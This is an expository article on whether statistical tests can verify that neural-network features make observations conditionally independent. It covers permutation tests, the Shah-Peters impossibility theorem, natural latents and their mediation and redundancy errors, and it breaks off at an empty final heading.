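# Can we verify that a model's features make observations independent?

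## Conditional independence and what a statistical test can establish

Two observations X and Y are conditionally independent given a third quantity F if, once F is known, learning X doesn't change the probability distribution of Y. Graphical models and several methods for inferring causes from data rely on this relation, as Shah and Peters explain in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2019).

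Conditional independence is also used in interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. Several proposals, including the theory of natural latents, hold that a good feature of a network accounts for all the dependence between certain observations, so that they are independent given the feature. For instance, the opening and closing paragraphs of a news report have a lot in common, and a feature that captured the report's subject might explain all of it. The claim that observations are independent given a feature is an exact statement about a probability distribution, but researchers only have a finite sample from that distribution. Whether the sample can confirm the statement depends on what a statistical test can establish and, to a surprising degree, on whether the feature F takes a few values or a continuum of them.

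T is the full input to the network, such as a text, and F is a function of T. X and Y may be two passages of T or two outputs of a model. A sample consists of n independent texts, and each text gives one value of X, one of Y and one of F.

### Activations and features

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into long lists of numbers called activations. A language model has one such list, a vector h, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. A feature is a quantity computed from the activations. The simplest features come from probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from h. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without labels. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it, the autoencoder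 maps h to a code z with many more entries than h and then reconstructs h from z, under a constraint that leaves only a few entries of z active at a time. Researchers use this method because many of them believe that a model represents several patterns in the same dimensions of its activations, which is called superposition. The autoencoder in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features, with a sparsity setting of 64 active at once. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to locate information about human preferences and autoencoders with 4,096 features to break that information into parts. A feature has a strength, but some methods use only whether it fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does both, selecting features by how informative their firing is about a text's label and then giving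 a classifier their average strength. The first use treats the feature F as binary and the second treats it as continuous, which matters a good deal for testing.

### The definition, with two examples

Write p(x,y|f) for the joint distribution of X and Y among texts where F = f. Conditional independence requires this distribution to factorize for every value f that can occur:

p(x,y|f) = p(x|f) · p(y|f)

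Dividing by p(x|f) gives the equivalent form p(y|x,f) = p(y|f). The Oxford lecture notes *Conditional Independence* describe the unconditional version as one variable being irrelevant to the other.

Suppose that X = 1 when the first paragraph of a text contains the word "court", that Y = 1 when the last paragraph contains "judge", and that F = 1 when a feature for legal subjects fires. An invented corpus of 1,000 texts might look like this:

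| Texts | X=1, Y=1 | X=1, Y=0 | X=0, Y=1 | X=0, Y=0 | Share with Y=1 when X=1 | Share with Y=1 when X=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 | 68% | 32% |
| F=1 (500) | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| F=0 (500) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 20% | 20% |

Across the whole corpus, texts that contain "court" are much more likely to contain "judge". Among legal texts alone, "court" makes "judge" no more or less likely, and the same is true among the other texts. F, which marks whether a text is legal, therefore explains the whole association.

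Conditioning can also create dependence. Let X = 1 when the first paragraph favours some proposal, let Y = 1 when the last paragraph does, and let F be a feature that fires when the two paragraphs agree:

| Texts | X=1, Y=1 | X=1, Y=0 | X=0, Y=1 | X=0, Y=0 | Share with Y=1 when X=1 | Share with Y=1 when X=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| F=1 (500) | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 100% | 0% |
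| F=0 (500) | 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Here X and Y are independent, but once F is known, each determines the other. This case matters in practice because F is a function of the whole text, and a network could compare one passage with another. Adding a feature to F can therefore make two passages dependent even if they were independent given the smaller set. If F is detailed enough to reconstruct T, it fixes every passage of T, and any two passages are trivially independent given F, so the claim is interesting only for features that leave most of the text undetermined.

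Conditional mutual information turns the yes-or-no property into an amount:

I(X;Y|F) = Σ p(x,y,f) · log₂ [ p(x,y|f) / ( p(x|f) · p(y|f) ) ]

The sum runs over all values of the three variables, with an integral in its place for continuous ones. The result is the average information, in bits, that X gives about Y once F is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given F. Conditioning on F lowers the information from 0.096 bits to zero in the first table and raises it from zero to one bit in the second.

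### Level and power

A statistical test is a rule that uses the n observed triples to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, which here is that X and Y are independent given F. This hypothesis covers a very large family of distributions because it does not specify how F varies or how X and Y each depend on F. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a test has level α, commonly 5%, if the probability of this error is at most α. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. A rule that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has a level and a power of 5%, so power is useful only to the extent that it exceeds the level.

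Many tests reach their level only as n grows, and this can happen in two ways. With uniform level, there is a sample size beyond which the type I error is under control (up to a margin as small as one likes) for every null distribution at once. With pointwise level, each null distribution has such a sample size, but the sizes may differ without limit: a hundred texts for one distribution, a million for the next. In symbols, where P ranges over the null distributions:

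- uniform: limsup over n of [ sup over P of P(reject) ] ≤ α
- pointwise: sup over P of [ limsup over n of P(reject) ] ≤ α

Pointwise and uniform guarantees differ only in the order of the two operations. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, points out that under a pointwise guarantee, for every n there may be null distributions that the test rejects with probability above α + 0.5. Statisticians accept this limitation even in the ordinary t-test for a zero mean, which has pointwise level for all distributions with finite variance and power tending to one against every nonzero mean. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a test with uniform level over that class has no useful power. Still, a pointwise guarantee does not cover any particular sample size, such as the 10,000 texts someone might have.

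### Not rejecting and verifying

Level and power are both probabilities of rejecting the null hypothesis, which suits a researcher who hopes to refute it. But here the interpretability claim is the null hypothesis. If a test does not reject it, the features may explain all the dependence, or the test may have been too weak to detect the dependence that remains.

This mistake has a long history in medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a sample size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by as much as the investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval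 included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Testing whether a feature makes observations independent also requires large samples. Suppose we have 100 texts with F = 1, half of them with X = 1, and the true probability that Y = 1 is 55% for texts with X = 1 and 45% for the others. A standard 5% test detects this remaining dependence in roughly one sample out of six. Even if Y = 1 were equally common in both halves of the sample, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −20 to +20 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 9,600 texts for each value of F.

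More data shrink the interval but never close it, for a general reason. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) studies consistent tests, whose errors vanish as the sample size n grows. It proves that, among tests that need only finitely precise measurements, a consistent test can also keep the error under a given hypothesis below a fixed bound exactly when that hypothesis is closed, meaning that it contains every distribution under consideration that its members approach. In one of the paper's examples, a coin lands heads with probability p. The hypothesis p ≤ 1/2 is closed, but p > 1/2 is not, because its members come arbitrarily close to a fair coin, which it excludes. Dependence is not closed either, because ever weaker dependences can approach independence, so no consistent test can guarantee that it seldom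 declares independence wrongly. If a test of the coin only has to distinguish p below 1/2 − ε from p above 1/2 + ε, both errors go to zero uniformly.

Verification therefore requires an upper bound on the dependence that remains. In terms of information, this is a number U, computed from the sample, such that I(X;Y|F) ≤ U holds with probability at least 95% whatever the true distribution. An equivalence test serves the same purpose. Its null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least some threshold ε, so rejecting it is evidence that the dependence is below ε. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) recommends reversing the null hypothesis in this way for algorithms that learn causal graphs, which usually delete the edge between two variables when a test fails to reject their independence. The reversed test controls the probability of falsely deleting an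 edge. The choice of ε depends on how much unexplained dependence the intended use of the features can tolerate.

### The permutation test

Without F, testing is remarkably easy. The permutation test works for observations of any kind, and its level holds at every sample size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give it in this form:

1. Choose a statistic that tends to be large when X and Y are dependent, such as the absolute value of their correlation, and compute it on the real pairs.
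2. Shuffle the X values among the texts at random, leave the Y values where they are, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle M times, say 999.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by M + 1. The result is the p-value. Reject independence if it is at most α.

If 12 of the 999 shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013, and a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. The 1 added to each count is the real arrangement. Without it, the p-value could be zero even when the null hypothesis is true.

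The test keeps its level because, if X and Y are independent, the X values are n independent draws from one distribution even given all the Y values, so every order of them is equally likely. The real order is then equivalent to another random shuffle, and the probability that its statistic ranks in the top fifty of the thousand is at most 5%. This bound holds for any distributions of X and Y and any n. A poorly chosen statistic, such as correlation for a U-shaped relation, reduces the test's power but doesn't affect its level.

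With a suitable statistic, the test also detects any dependence eventually. Sutherland proves that some sequence of tests has level α at every sample size and, with probability one, makes only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate. The construction lowers the level to α/n² at sample size n, which keeps the sum of the false-rejection probabilities over all n finite. But the user never learns at which n the mistakes have stopped. The permutation test also gives no upper bound on the dependence. Two real-valued observations can depend on each other through oscillations too fine for n samples to resolve, and making the oscillations finer need not reduce I(X;Y). An upper bound therefore requires either variables that take few values or some assumption about the distribution.

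### From a discrete F to a continuous one

When F takes only a few values, we can test conditional independence by grouping the texts by their value of F and shuffling X only within each group. In the first table above, we would shuffle X among the 500 legal texts and, separately, among the 500 others. Shuffling across the whole corpus would be wrong, because it would destroy the association that F explains and make the real data look extreme. Within a group, every text's X comes from the same distribution p(x|f), so under the null hypothesis all orders are again equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this "local" permutation test has level α at every sample size. Sutherland extends the stronger result, which guarantees a finite number of mistakes, to any discrete F, even one with infinitely many values, by assigning level α/2 to the first value that appears in the data, α/4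 to the next, and so on, so that the total never exceeds α. If X and Y also take few values, confidence intervals within the groups give the upper bound that verification requires.

The test can exchange X values only between texts that share the same F, so it has more data when there are more such pairs. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so in a sample of 10,000 texts, many will have an F that no other text shares unless the features are strongly related.

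Reducing F to fewer values makes its values repeat again, but it also changes the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a feature's strength influences both X and Y, and X and Y are independent given the exact strength. The texts where the feature fires include both strong and weak cases, so X and Y will usually be dependent among them. A test that conditions only on whether the feature fires would then correctly reject independence given firing, but this wouldn't show that X and Y are dependent given the exact strength.

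If F is continuous, the test has a valid level but no power. No two texts share a value of F, so each group contains one text and the only permissible shuffle leaves the data unchanged. The p-value is therefore always 1, and the test never rejects. Finite computer precision makes activations technically discrete, but this hardly helps when two texts would have to match on dozens of feature strengths at once. A single autoencoder feature is a partial exception because it is exactly zero on every text where it does not fire. Shuffling those texts tests independence where the feature is inactive, but the texts where it fires are presumably the ones that prompted the claim.

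Any other comparison has to pool texts whose values of F are close but different. The differences in F within a pool can make X and Y vary together, which looks just like a dependence that F fails to explain. Pooling is safe if the distribution of X and Y changes only gradually with F, but the sample alone cannot be relied on to justify this smoothness assumption. Shah and Peters proved that, without some restriction of this kind, a test that keeps its false positive rate at or below a chosen level for every continuous null distribution cannot reject more often than that level under any alternative.

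## The claim that a latent variable makes observations independent

Shah and Peters' theorem limits how well data can test whether X and Y are independent given F. No data could refute the weaker claim that some variable makes X and Y independent. Even a claim about a particular feature can be true for uninteresting reasons.

### Local independence and common causes

The idea is older than neural networks. Psychologists who design tests usually assume local independence, which means that a pupil's answers to different questions are independent given the pupil's ability. Across all pupils the answers correlate, because able pupils get more questions right. Among pupils of equal ability, though, a right answer to one question should carry no information about another. Ability is a latent variable, which a model includes but nobody observes directly. The assumption often fails when two questions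 concern the same reading passage, since a pupil who misunderstood the passage will probably get both wrong.

The same condition appears in the search for causes. If fever and headaches tend to occur together, we look for a disease that produces both. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) use as their main criterion for such a common cause that the observations are independent given the cause. They prove that two-valued variables have a latent variable meeting this criterion exactly when they have a joint probability distribution. This restriction matters in quantum mechanics, where experimenters cannot measure some quantities together. Any properties we record for the same texts have a joint distribution, so a suitable latent variable always exists for them.

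The proof constructs a latent variable that makes the observations independent. In the corpus where X marks the word "court" and Y marks "judge", let the latent variable take a different value for each of the four combinations of X and Y. Once we know the combination, X and Y are constants, and constants are independent of each other. Suppes and Zanotti call this variable artificial and think it has little scientific interest.

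The claim has more content when it restricts the latent variable. *Some remarks on hidden variables and the EPR paradox* gives another of their theorems, for two variables X and Y that take the values 1 and −1 and disagree equally often in each direction. A latent variable F that makes X and Y independent and gives them the same conditional mean exists if and only if their correlation is not negative. The "only if" part holds because the covariance of X and Y then equals the variance of their shared conditional mean, which cannot be negative. A negative correlation would therefore refute this version of the claim. In interpretability, the restriction is instead that F is a specific quantity computed from the network.

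### Why mediation alone is cheap

A variable F is a mediator between X and Y if X and Y are independent given F. This statistical mediation is a property of the joint distribution of the three variables and involves no intervention. Causal mediation, by contrast, concerns whether an intervention's effect passes through some component of the network.

Even with F specified, mediation is easy to achieve. F can make X and Y trivially independent without fixing the whole text, because X itself is a mediator. If some features let us reconstruct the opening paragraph of a news report, conditioning on them would make that paragraph independent of the closing paragraph, and of everything else, even if none of the features concerned the report's subject.

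One response is to look for the simplest mediator. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (June 2026) explains how Aaron Wyner did this in 1975, measuring a mediator's complexity by I(X,Y;F), the information it carries about the pair. When X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy with a 10% chance of error, the two share 0.531 bits, but the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits.

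The legal-subject feature in the corpus of 1,000 texts happens to be the simplest possible mediator in this sense. It has the form of Wyner's solution, in which X and Y are independent noisy copies of a fair bit, here with 20% noise. It carries 0.46 bits about the pair, nearly five times the 0.096 bits that "court" and "judge" share. A feature that completely explains a dependence may therefore have to carry much more information than the dependence itself, and a test of mediation doesn't show whether the excess is necessary.

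### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add a second condition, derived from a question about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X and Y, but each explains the pair with a different latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's without knowing which one he uses. This matters for interpretability because one of them could be a person and the other a neural network.

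Both agents' variables have to be mediators, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions, taken over the first. F is a mediator to within ε if

D( p(x,y,f) ‖ p(f) · p(x|f) · p(y|f) ) ≤ ε

The factor p(f) cancels in the ratio, so the mediation error is simply the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|F).

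The additional condition is redundancy: each observation alone must be enough to determine F. Its approximate form uses the conditional entropy H(F|X), the average number of bits needed to specify F for someone who knows X:

H(F|X) ≤ ε and H(F|Y) ≤ ε

The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is redundant over small patches of the frame because any one patch reveals the colour. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

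Mediation and redundancy are each easy to satisfy alone. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy compare two trivial variables. A constant has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is I(X;Y). A copy of X has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is H(X|Y), and by symmetry a copy of Y has redundancy error H(Y|X). So every pair of observations has a latent variable whose largest error is at most the smallest of these three numbers. An error in bits therefore means little until we compare it with them.

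The legal-subject feature fails this comparison. Its mediation error is zero, but a single word leaves the subject of a text quite uncertain, so H(F|X) is 0.72 bits. A constant's largest error is only 0.096 bits. The feature would do much better if X and Y were whole paragraphs that had only their subject in common, and each made the subject almost certain. Both of the feature's errors would then be close to zero, while the constant's largest error would be nearly one bit.

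### What the two conditions guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let F be a mediator between the observations X and Y, and let G be a redundant variable. In the exact case, G = a(X) = b(Y) for some functions a and b. Given any value of F, X and Y are independent, so a(X) and b(Y) are too. Since both equal G, G is independent of itself given that value, and only a constant is independent of itself. G therefore has a single value for each value of F, which makes it a function of F.

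Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with graphical rules. The same bound follows from two facts about entropy:

- H(G|F) = I(G;X|F) + H(G|F,X)
- I(G;X|F) ≤ I(X;Y|F) + H(G|F,Y)

The equation splits the uncertainty about G into a part that X removes and a part that remains, and the remainder is at most the redundancy error. The inequality limits the part that X removes: it cannot exceed what X tells us about Y plus whatever Y leaves open about G. Together they give

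H(G|F) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the mediation error of F and ε_red bounds both redundancy errors of G.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so any mediator that Bob uses determines it. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a mediator and is a function of any mediator Bob might choose, it must be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, since X and Y are both trivial mediators. It is then redundant, and therefore a natural latent. Together, these two directions give the translatability theorem, that a mediator is guaranteed to be a function of every other mediator if and only if it is a natural latent. So two exact natural latents over the same observations determine each other.

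Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the central theorem numerically with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times to get X, then another 1,000 times to get Y. The bias F mediates exactly between the batches, meaning that they are independent given F. G is the median of the first batch, that is, whether most of its flips were heads. X determines G, while Y leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of cases in which the bias is within 0.03 of one half, where the majority in the first batch is hard to guess.

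With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Since X has no redundancy error, counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation, so the bound is fairly tight here.

But the majority is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information because their counts of heads tend to be close, and knowing only which side had the majority leaves about 2.9 of those bits shared. Knowing the bias leaves none, but neither batch determines the bias exactly. The theorem relates the two variables but doesn't imply that any single variable meets both conditions well.

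### Temperature, parity and the choice of observations

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X and Y be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two chunks of the gas, large enough to contain many molecules and not too close together. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either chunk, so it is approximately redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, we expect the details of the two chunks to be nearly independent given the temperature. This argument for mediation comes from physics, and nobody could test independence between two lists of some 10²⁰ molecular states by sampling them. There is no comparable theory of what makes paragraphs independent.

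The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an even or odd number of ones, and no single bit reveals it. Let X and Y be random strings of ten bits, independent except that their parities always match. No bit of X correlates with any bit of Y, yet the mutual information between the strings is exactly one bit. Parity is an exact natural latent because each string determines it and the strings are independent given its value. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observations are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint a(X) = b(Y).

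Suppose we observe three bits X, Y and Z, where X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z = 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the bits are independent, so a variable that each bit determines on its own must be constant. Conditioning on a constant doesn't remove the one bit of dependence among the three, so they have no exact natural latent. If we treat Y and Z as one observation, however, the pair determines X, so X is an exact natural latent between X and (Y,Z).

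Whether a natural latent exists can thus depend on how we divide the data into observations. The theorems assume a fixed division that both agents share. We can divide a text into words, sentences, paragraphs or arbitrary halves, and a researcher who tries several divisions and reports the most favourable has chosen the hypothesis after seeing the data. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also grows with the number of observations, so they recommend combining many small observations into a few large chunks.

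### Noise and continuous variables

Exact natural latents do not survive noise. *Two Classical Answers* illustrates this with a fair bit X and a copy Y that is sometimes replaced by a new random bit. If Y is never replaced, X and Y share one bit, and each of them determines it. If Y is replaced 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits, and at 10% they share 0.714. But any chance of replacement makes every combination of X and Y possible, and then only a constant is redundant. Whether a latent meets the exact definition therefore depends on which combinations have probability zero. A sample cannot establish this, because a combination missing from 10,000 texts could still have a probability of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The approximate definition is much less sensitive to noise. At 1% replacement, X is a mediator with a redundancy error of only 0.045 bits.

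If a feature F is continuous and X leaves even a little uncertainty about it, H(F|X) is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. We can round F, as Carol in effect does by reporting only the majority, or weaken redundancy to I(F;Y|X) ≤ ε and I(F;X|Y) ≤ ε, which mean that once we know one observation, the other adds little information about F. Researchers call a variable that meets the weaker conditions a stochastic natural latent, since it may also contain random noise. For some time, it was an open problem whether a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. Alfred and Jeremy found a fatal flaw in a proposed proof, then searched numerically over variables with two or three values. In that search, the best deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. *Redux: Stochastic Natural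 Latent Implies Deterministic* offers a new proof.

Even the weaker conditions leave a minimum error when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, with correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Suppes and Zanotti noted that a Gaussian variable whose correlation with each observation is √ρ mediates exactly. But *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) proves that any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1+ρ) bits for one of the observations. This bound is 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9 and rises towards half a bit as the observations become nearly identical. The coin's bias has the same problem. A second batch of flips as long as the first halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the batches are.

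Allowing some mediation error helps, but for highly correlated Gaussian observations, the best compromise still has errors of about 0.2 bits on each condition. At ρ = 0.99 the observations have 2.8 bits of mutual information, so errors of 0.2 bits may be acceptable, but a test that required errors near zero would reject every possible feature. Network activations need not be Gaussian, and *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* describes the Gaussian case as a toy model.

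### Tiny mixtures

The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the two agents agree exactly on the distribution of X and Y. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, shows that the theorems' conclusions can fail when the agents agree only approximately.

Let X and Y each consist of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that Y is an exact copy of X, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the two being independent. Bob is almost certain that they are independent, but assigns the same probability to Y being a copy. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million.

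For Alice, X is a natural latent. It has zero mediation error, and its redundancy error is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with a mediation error of the same size. The two variables differ by a million bits in how much information they contain about X, yet both satisfy the definition almost perfectly.

Some readers of the post doubted that this is a defect, since a short piece of decisive evidence can rightly change how someone divides up the world. Fifty bits is also enough that a single pair (X,Y) would almost certainly show whether Alice or Bob was right. The post considers other measures of distance and a natural latent obtained by resampling the observations. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies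 about X. An addendum proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound is weak and worsens as the number of observations grows. Another option is to require both latents to be natural under one true distribution.

A researcher who studies one feature on one corpus has already taken that last option, but rare events still cause trouble when the distribution must be estimated from a sample. Suppose that X and Y are passages of 10,000 random bits each, and that they are independent except in one text out of 10,000, where Y is an exact copy of X. Then I(X;Y) is about one bit. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no copies, in which case it can't be distinguished from a sample where X and Y are always independent. A constant feature would seem to explain everything, although its true mediation error is about one bit. The error is an average, and when the observations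 are long, a few rare texts can supply nearly all of it. Estimating information from samples therefore requires some limit on how much unseen texts can contribute.

It also matters which distribution we sample. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader asked whether X and Y must in fact be independent given the latent variable or only according to the agent's model. The answer was that independence under the model is enough. A sample of human writing tests independence in human writing, but a language model that predicts such writing imperfectly has a somewhat different distribution. Approximate agreement between the two is not always enough, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

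### Attempts to find natural latents

Most calculations so far start from a known distribution. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a general method, which draws a new value for each observation from its distribution given all the others and uses the set of new values as the latent variable. Resampling should preserve what the observations have in common and remove the noise specific to each. The post proves that, for three or more observations, if a good natural latent exists, the resampled one is worse only by a bounded factor. A poor resampled latent can therefore show that no good natural latent exists.

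The post tests the recipe on 24 noisy measurements of one Gaussian quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's own standard deviation. The errors below are in bits, and redundancy has its weaker, stochastic form:

| Latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error for a single measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying quantity | 0 | 2.139 |
| The resampled measurements | 0.001 | 2.131 |

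The recipe does about as well as the true source of the correlations, but neither variable is close to natural, because one noisy measurement reveals much less than all 24 do. Splitting the measurements into two groups of 12 would reduce the underlying quantity's redundancy error to 0.49 bits, close to the half-bit limit. These figures all come from a known covariance matrix. For text, the recipe would require the distribution of each passage given the others, which is harder to obtain than the feature under test.

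Other methods avoid some of this work. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests a single objective that may be easier to compute than the two conditions. A comment on *Two Classical Answers* mentions CorEx, a method by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan that searches data for latent variables with low mediation error. But low error on the data used for the search is weak evidence, because the search selected the variable for having low error on that data.

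No published experiment appears to have measured the mediation error of features in a trained neural network. The closest is *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), in which a language model wrote ordinary text while being steered along sparse autoencoder directions. The steering switched between directions according to a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Transformers represented their uncertainty about the chain's hidden state in the geometric pattern that theory predicts, though this pattern was not the dominant one in the activations, perhaps because each state also took part in other latent variables. The result shows that a network can track a latent variable whose true values are known to the researchers, but not that the variable makes passages independent. In natural-looking text it presumably would not, because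 the passages also share a topic, a style and many other properties.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* proposes, but does not run, a test of whether shared concepts in learned representations lose whole components one at a time as observations grow less similar. One of the two *Natural Latents* authors was sceptical of any such shortcut, writing in the discussion of their paper that people who apply the theory directly to language models are probably "very deeply confused".

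## Why no test of conditional independence works without assumptions

The impossibility theorem of Shah and Peters concerns a sample of n independent triples (X,Y,F) and has four premises:

- F has a probability density, so no single value of F has positive probability. X and Y may be continuous or discrete.
- The null hypothesis contains every distribution of this kind under which X and Y are independent given F. The result is the same if we keep only the distributions that lie inside some bounded box.
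- The test is any rule that turns the n triples into a decision, with or without the help of random numbers.
- The test has level α at sample size n for this whole null hypothesis.

The test therefore rejects with probability at most α under every dependent distribution too, so it does no better than rejecting at random. This holds however strong the dependence is and however many texts we have. A corollary shows that tests with uniform level also have limiting power of at most α against every alternative.

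Bahadur and Savage's result about the t-test depends on rare, enormous values that can shift a mean without appearing in the sample, so bounding the data removes that problem. The theorem on conditional independence holds even for data in a bounded box. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) proves the same result when X and Y take only a few values each, so the difficulty comes entirely from F. If Y records which of two sources a text came from, the theorem also rules out an assumption-free test of whether X has the same distribution given F in both sources.

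### Hiding an observation in the digits of F

The proof shows that for any conditionally dependent distribution, we can construct a conditionally independent one that closely resembles it. Again let X be 1 if a text's first paragraph contains "court" and 0 otherwise, let Y indicate "judge" in its last paragraph in the same way, and let F be the strength of some feature, between 0 and 1. Take any distribution Q under which X and Y are dependent given F. We get a new distribution P by replacing the thirtieth decimal of F with a random odd digit when X = 1 and a random even digit when X = 0.

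This moves F by less than 10⁻²⁹, but now F determines X. X and Y are therefore independent given F, so P belongs to the null hypothesis. A test that uses only the first 29 decimals of F must reject equally often under P and under Q. If the test has level α, it rejects with probability at most α under P, so its power against Q is also at most α.

A test that uses forty decimals of F would detect the change, but then we can use the forty-first. For tests that use F to unlimited precision, Shah and Peters need two more steps. They first use a finite union of boxes to approximate the set of samples for which the test rejects, which makes sufficiently late digits almost irrelevant. The approximation fails on a small set of samples, and an unlucky choice of P might put most of its probability there. They therefore construct a huge number of encodings of X in F, whose distributions barely overlap.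 A small set cannot have a large probability under all of them, so at least one encoding gives a suitable P. If X is continuous, they store its leading digits in F and add a little independent noise to X.

Neykov and colleagues build the imitation more simply. They divide the ranges of X, Y and F into m equal intervals each, then divide every interval of F into m² small pieces, one for each pair of an X interval and a Y interval. Given a triple from Q, they keep F in its interval but move it to a random point in the piece for the intervals containing X and Y. They then redraw X and Y independently and uniformly within those intervals. The new F determines which intervals contain X and Y but gives no information about their positions within those intervals, so X and Y are independent given the new F. No value moves by more than 1/m of its range.

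The shortest proof is in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and it assumes that the test keeps its level α for discrete distributions too. We draw a long list of M texts from Q, then draw n texts from the list with replacement. Each text on the list has a different value of F, so within the list F determines X and Y, which makes them independent given F. The test therefore rejects independence with probability at most α. But n draws from the list differ from n new draws from Q only if some text comes up twice, which has probability at most n(n−1)/(2M). With 10,000 texts and a list of five billion, this is 1%, so a 5% test has power of at most 6% against Q. A longer list brings this bound on power as close to 5% as we like.

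Such a list is much like a real corpus. In a fixed corpus where no two texts share a value of F, conditional independence holds exactly, whatever F measures. A researcher's claim of conditional independence can therefore be false only if it is about a wider population of texts or a coarser version of F.

### Why distance from the null hypothesis doesn't help

In many problems where no test works, the null hypothesis contains distributions almost identical to each alternative. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Shah and Peters show that conditional independence is different, because some conditionally dependent distributions are far from every conditionally independent one.

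In their example, F is uniform between −1 and 1 and unrelated to X and Y. The pair (X,Y) is uniform on two squares, one where both values lie between 0 and 1 and one where both lie between −1 and 0, so X and Y always have the same sign. Call this distribution Q, and let P be any distribution in the same box under which X and Y are independent given F. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, and write f(F) and g(F) for the means of X and Y given F under P. The proof compares the average of the product

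ψ = (X − f(F)) · (Y − g(F))

under the two distributions. Under P the average is zero, because X and Y are independent given F. Under Q it equals the average of XY, which is 1/4, plus the average of f(F)g(F). That second average would also be 1/4 if P and Q agreed on the averages involved, and replacing one distribution by the other costs at most 4δ. So the average of ψ under Q is at least 1/2 − 4δ. Since ψ lies between −4 and 4, its averages under P and Q can differ by at most 8δ. Hence 12δ ≥ 1/2, and δ is at least 1/24.

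Some event always has a noticeably different probability under Q than under P, but which event depends on P. When we hide X in the thirtieth decimal of F, the event is that this digit is odd exactly when X = 1. It always happens under P and happens half the time if F is unrelated to X, so someone who knew which digit to check could nearly settle the matter with ten texts. But the null hypothesis also contains distributions that use the thirty-first decimal, the thirty-second, and every more complicated code, and the test must keep its level for all of them. Suppose we choose the digit at random from a long enough list and then draw all n texts. The distribution of the sample is then very close in total variation to that of a sample from Q. Since the test rejects with probability at most α whichever digit we chose, it can reject a sample from Q with probability only slightly above α.

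### Independence cannot be certified either

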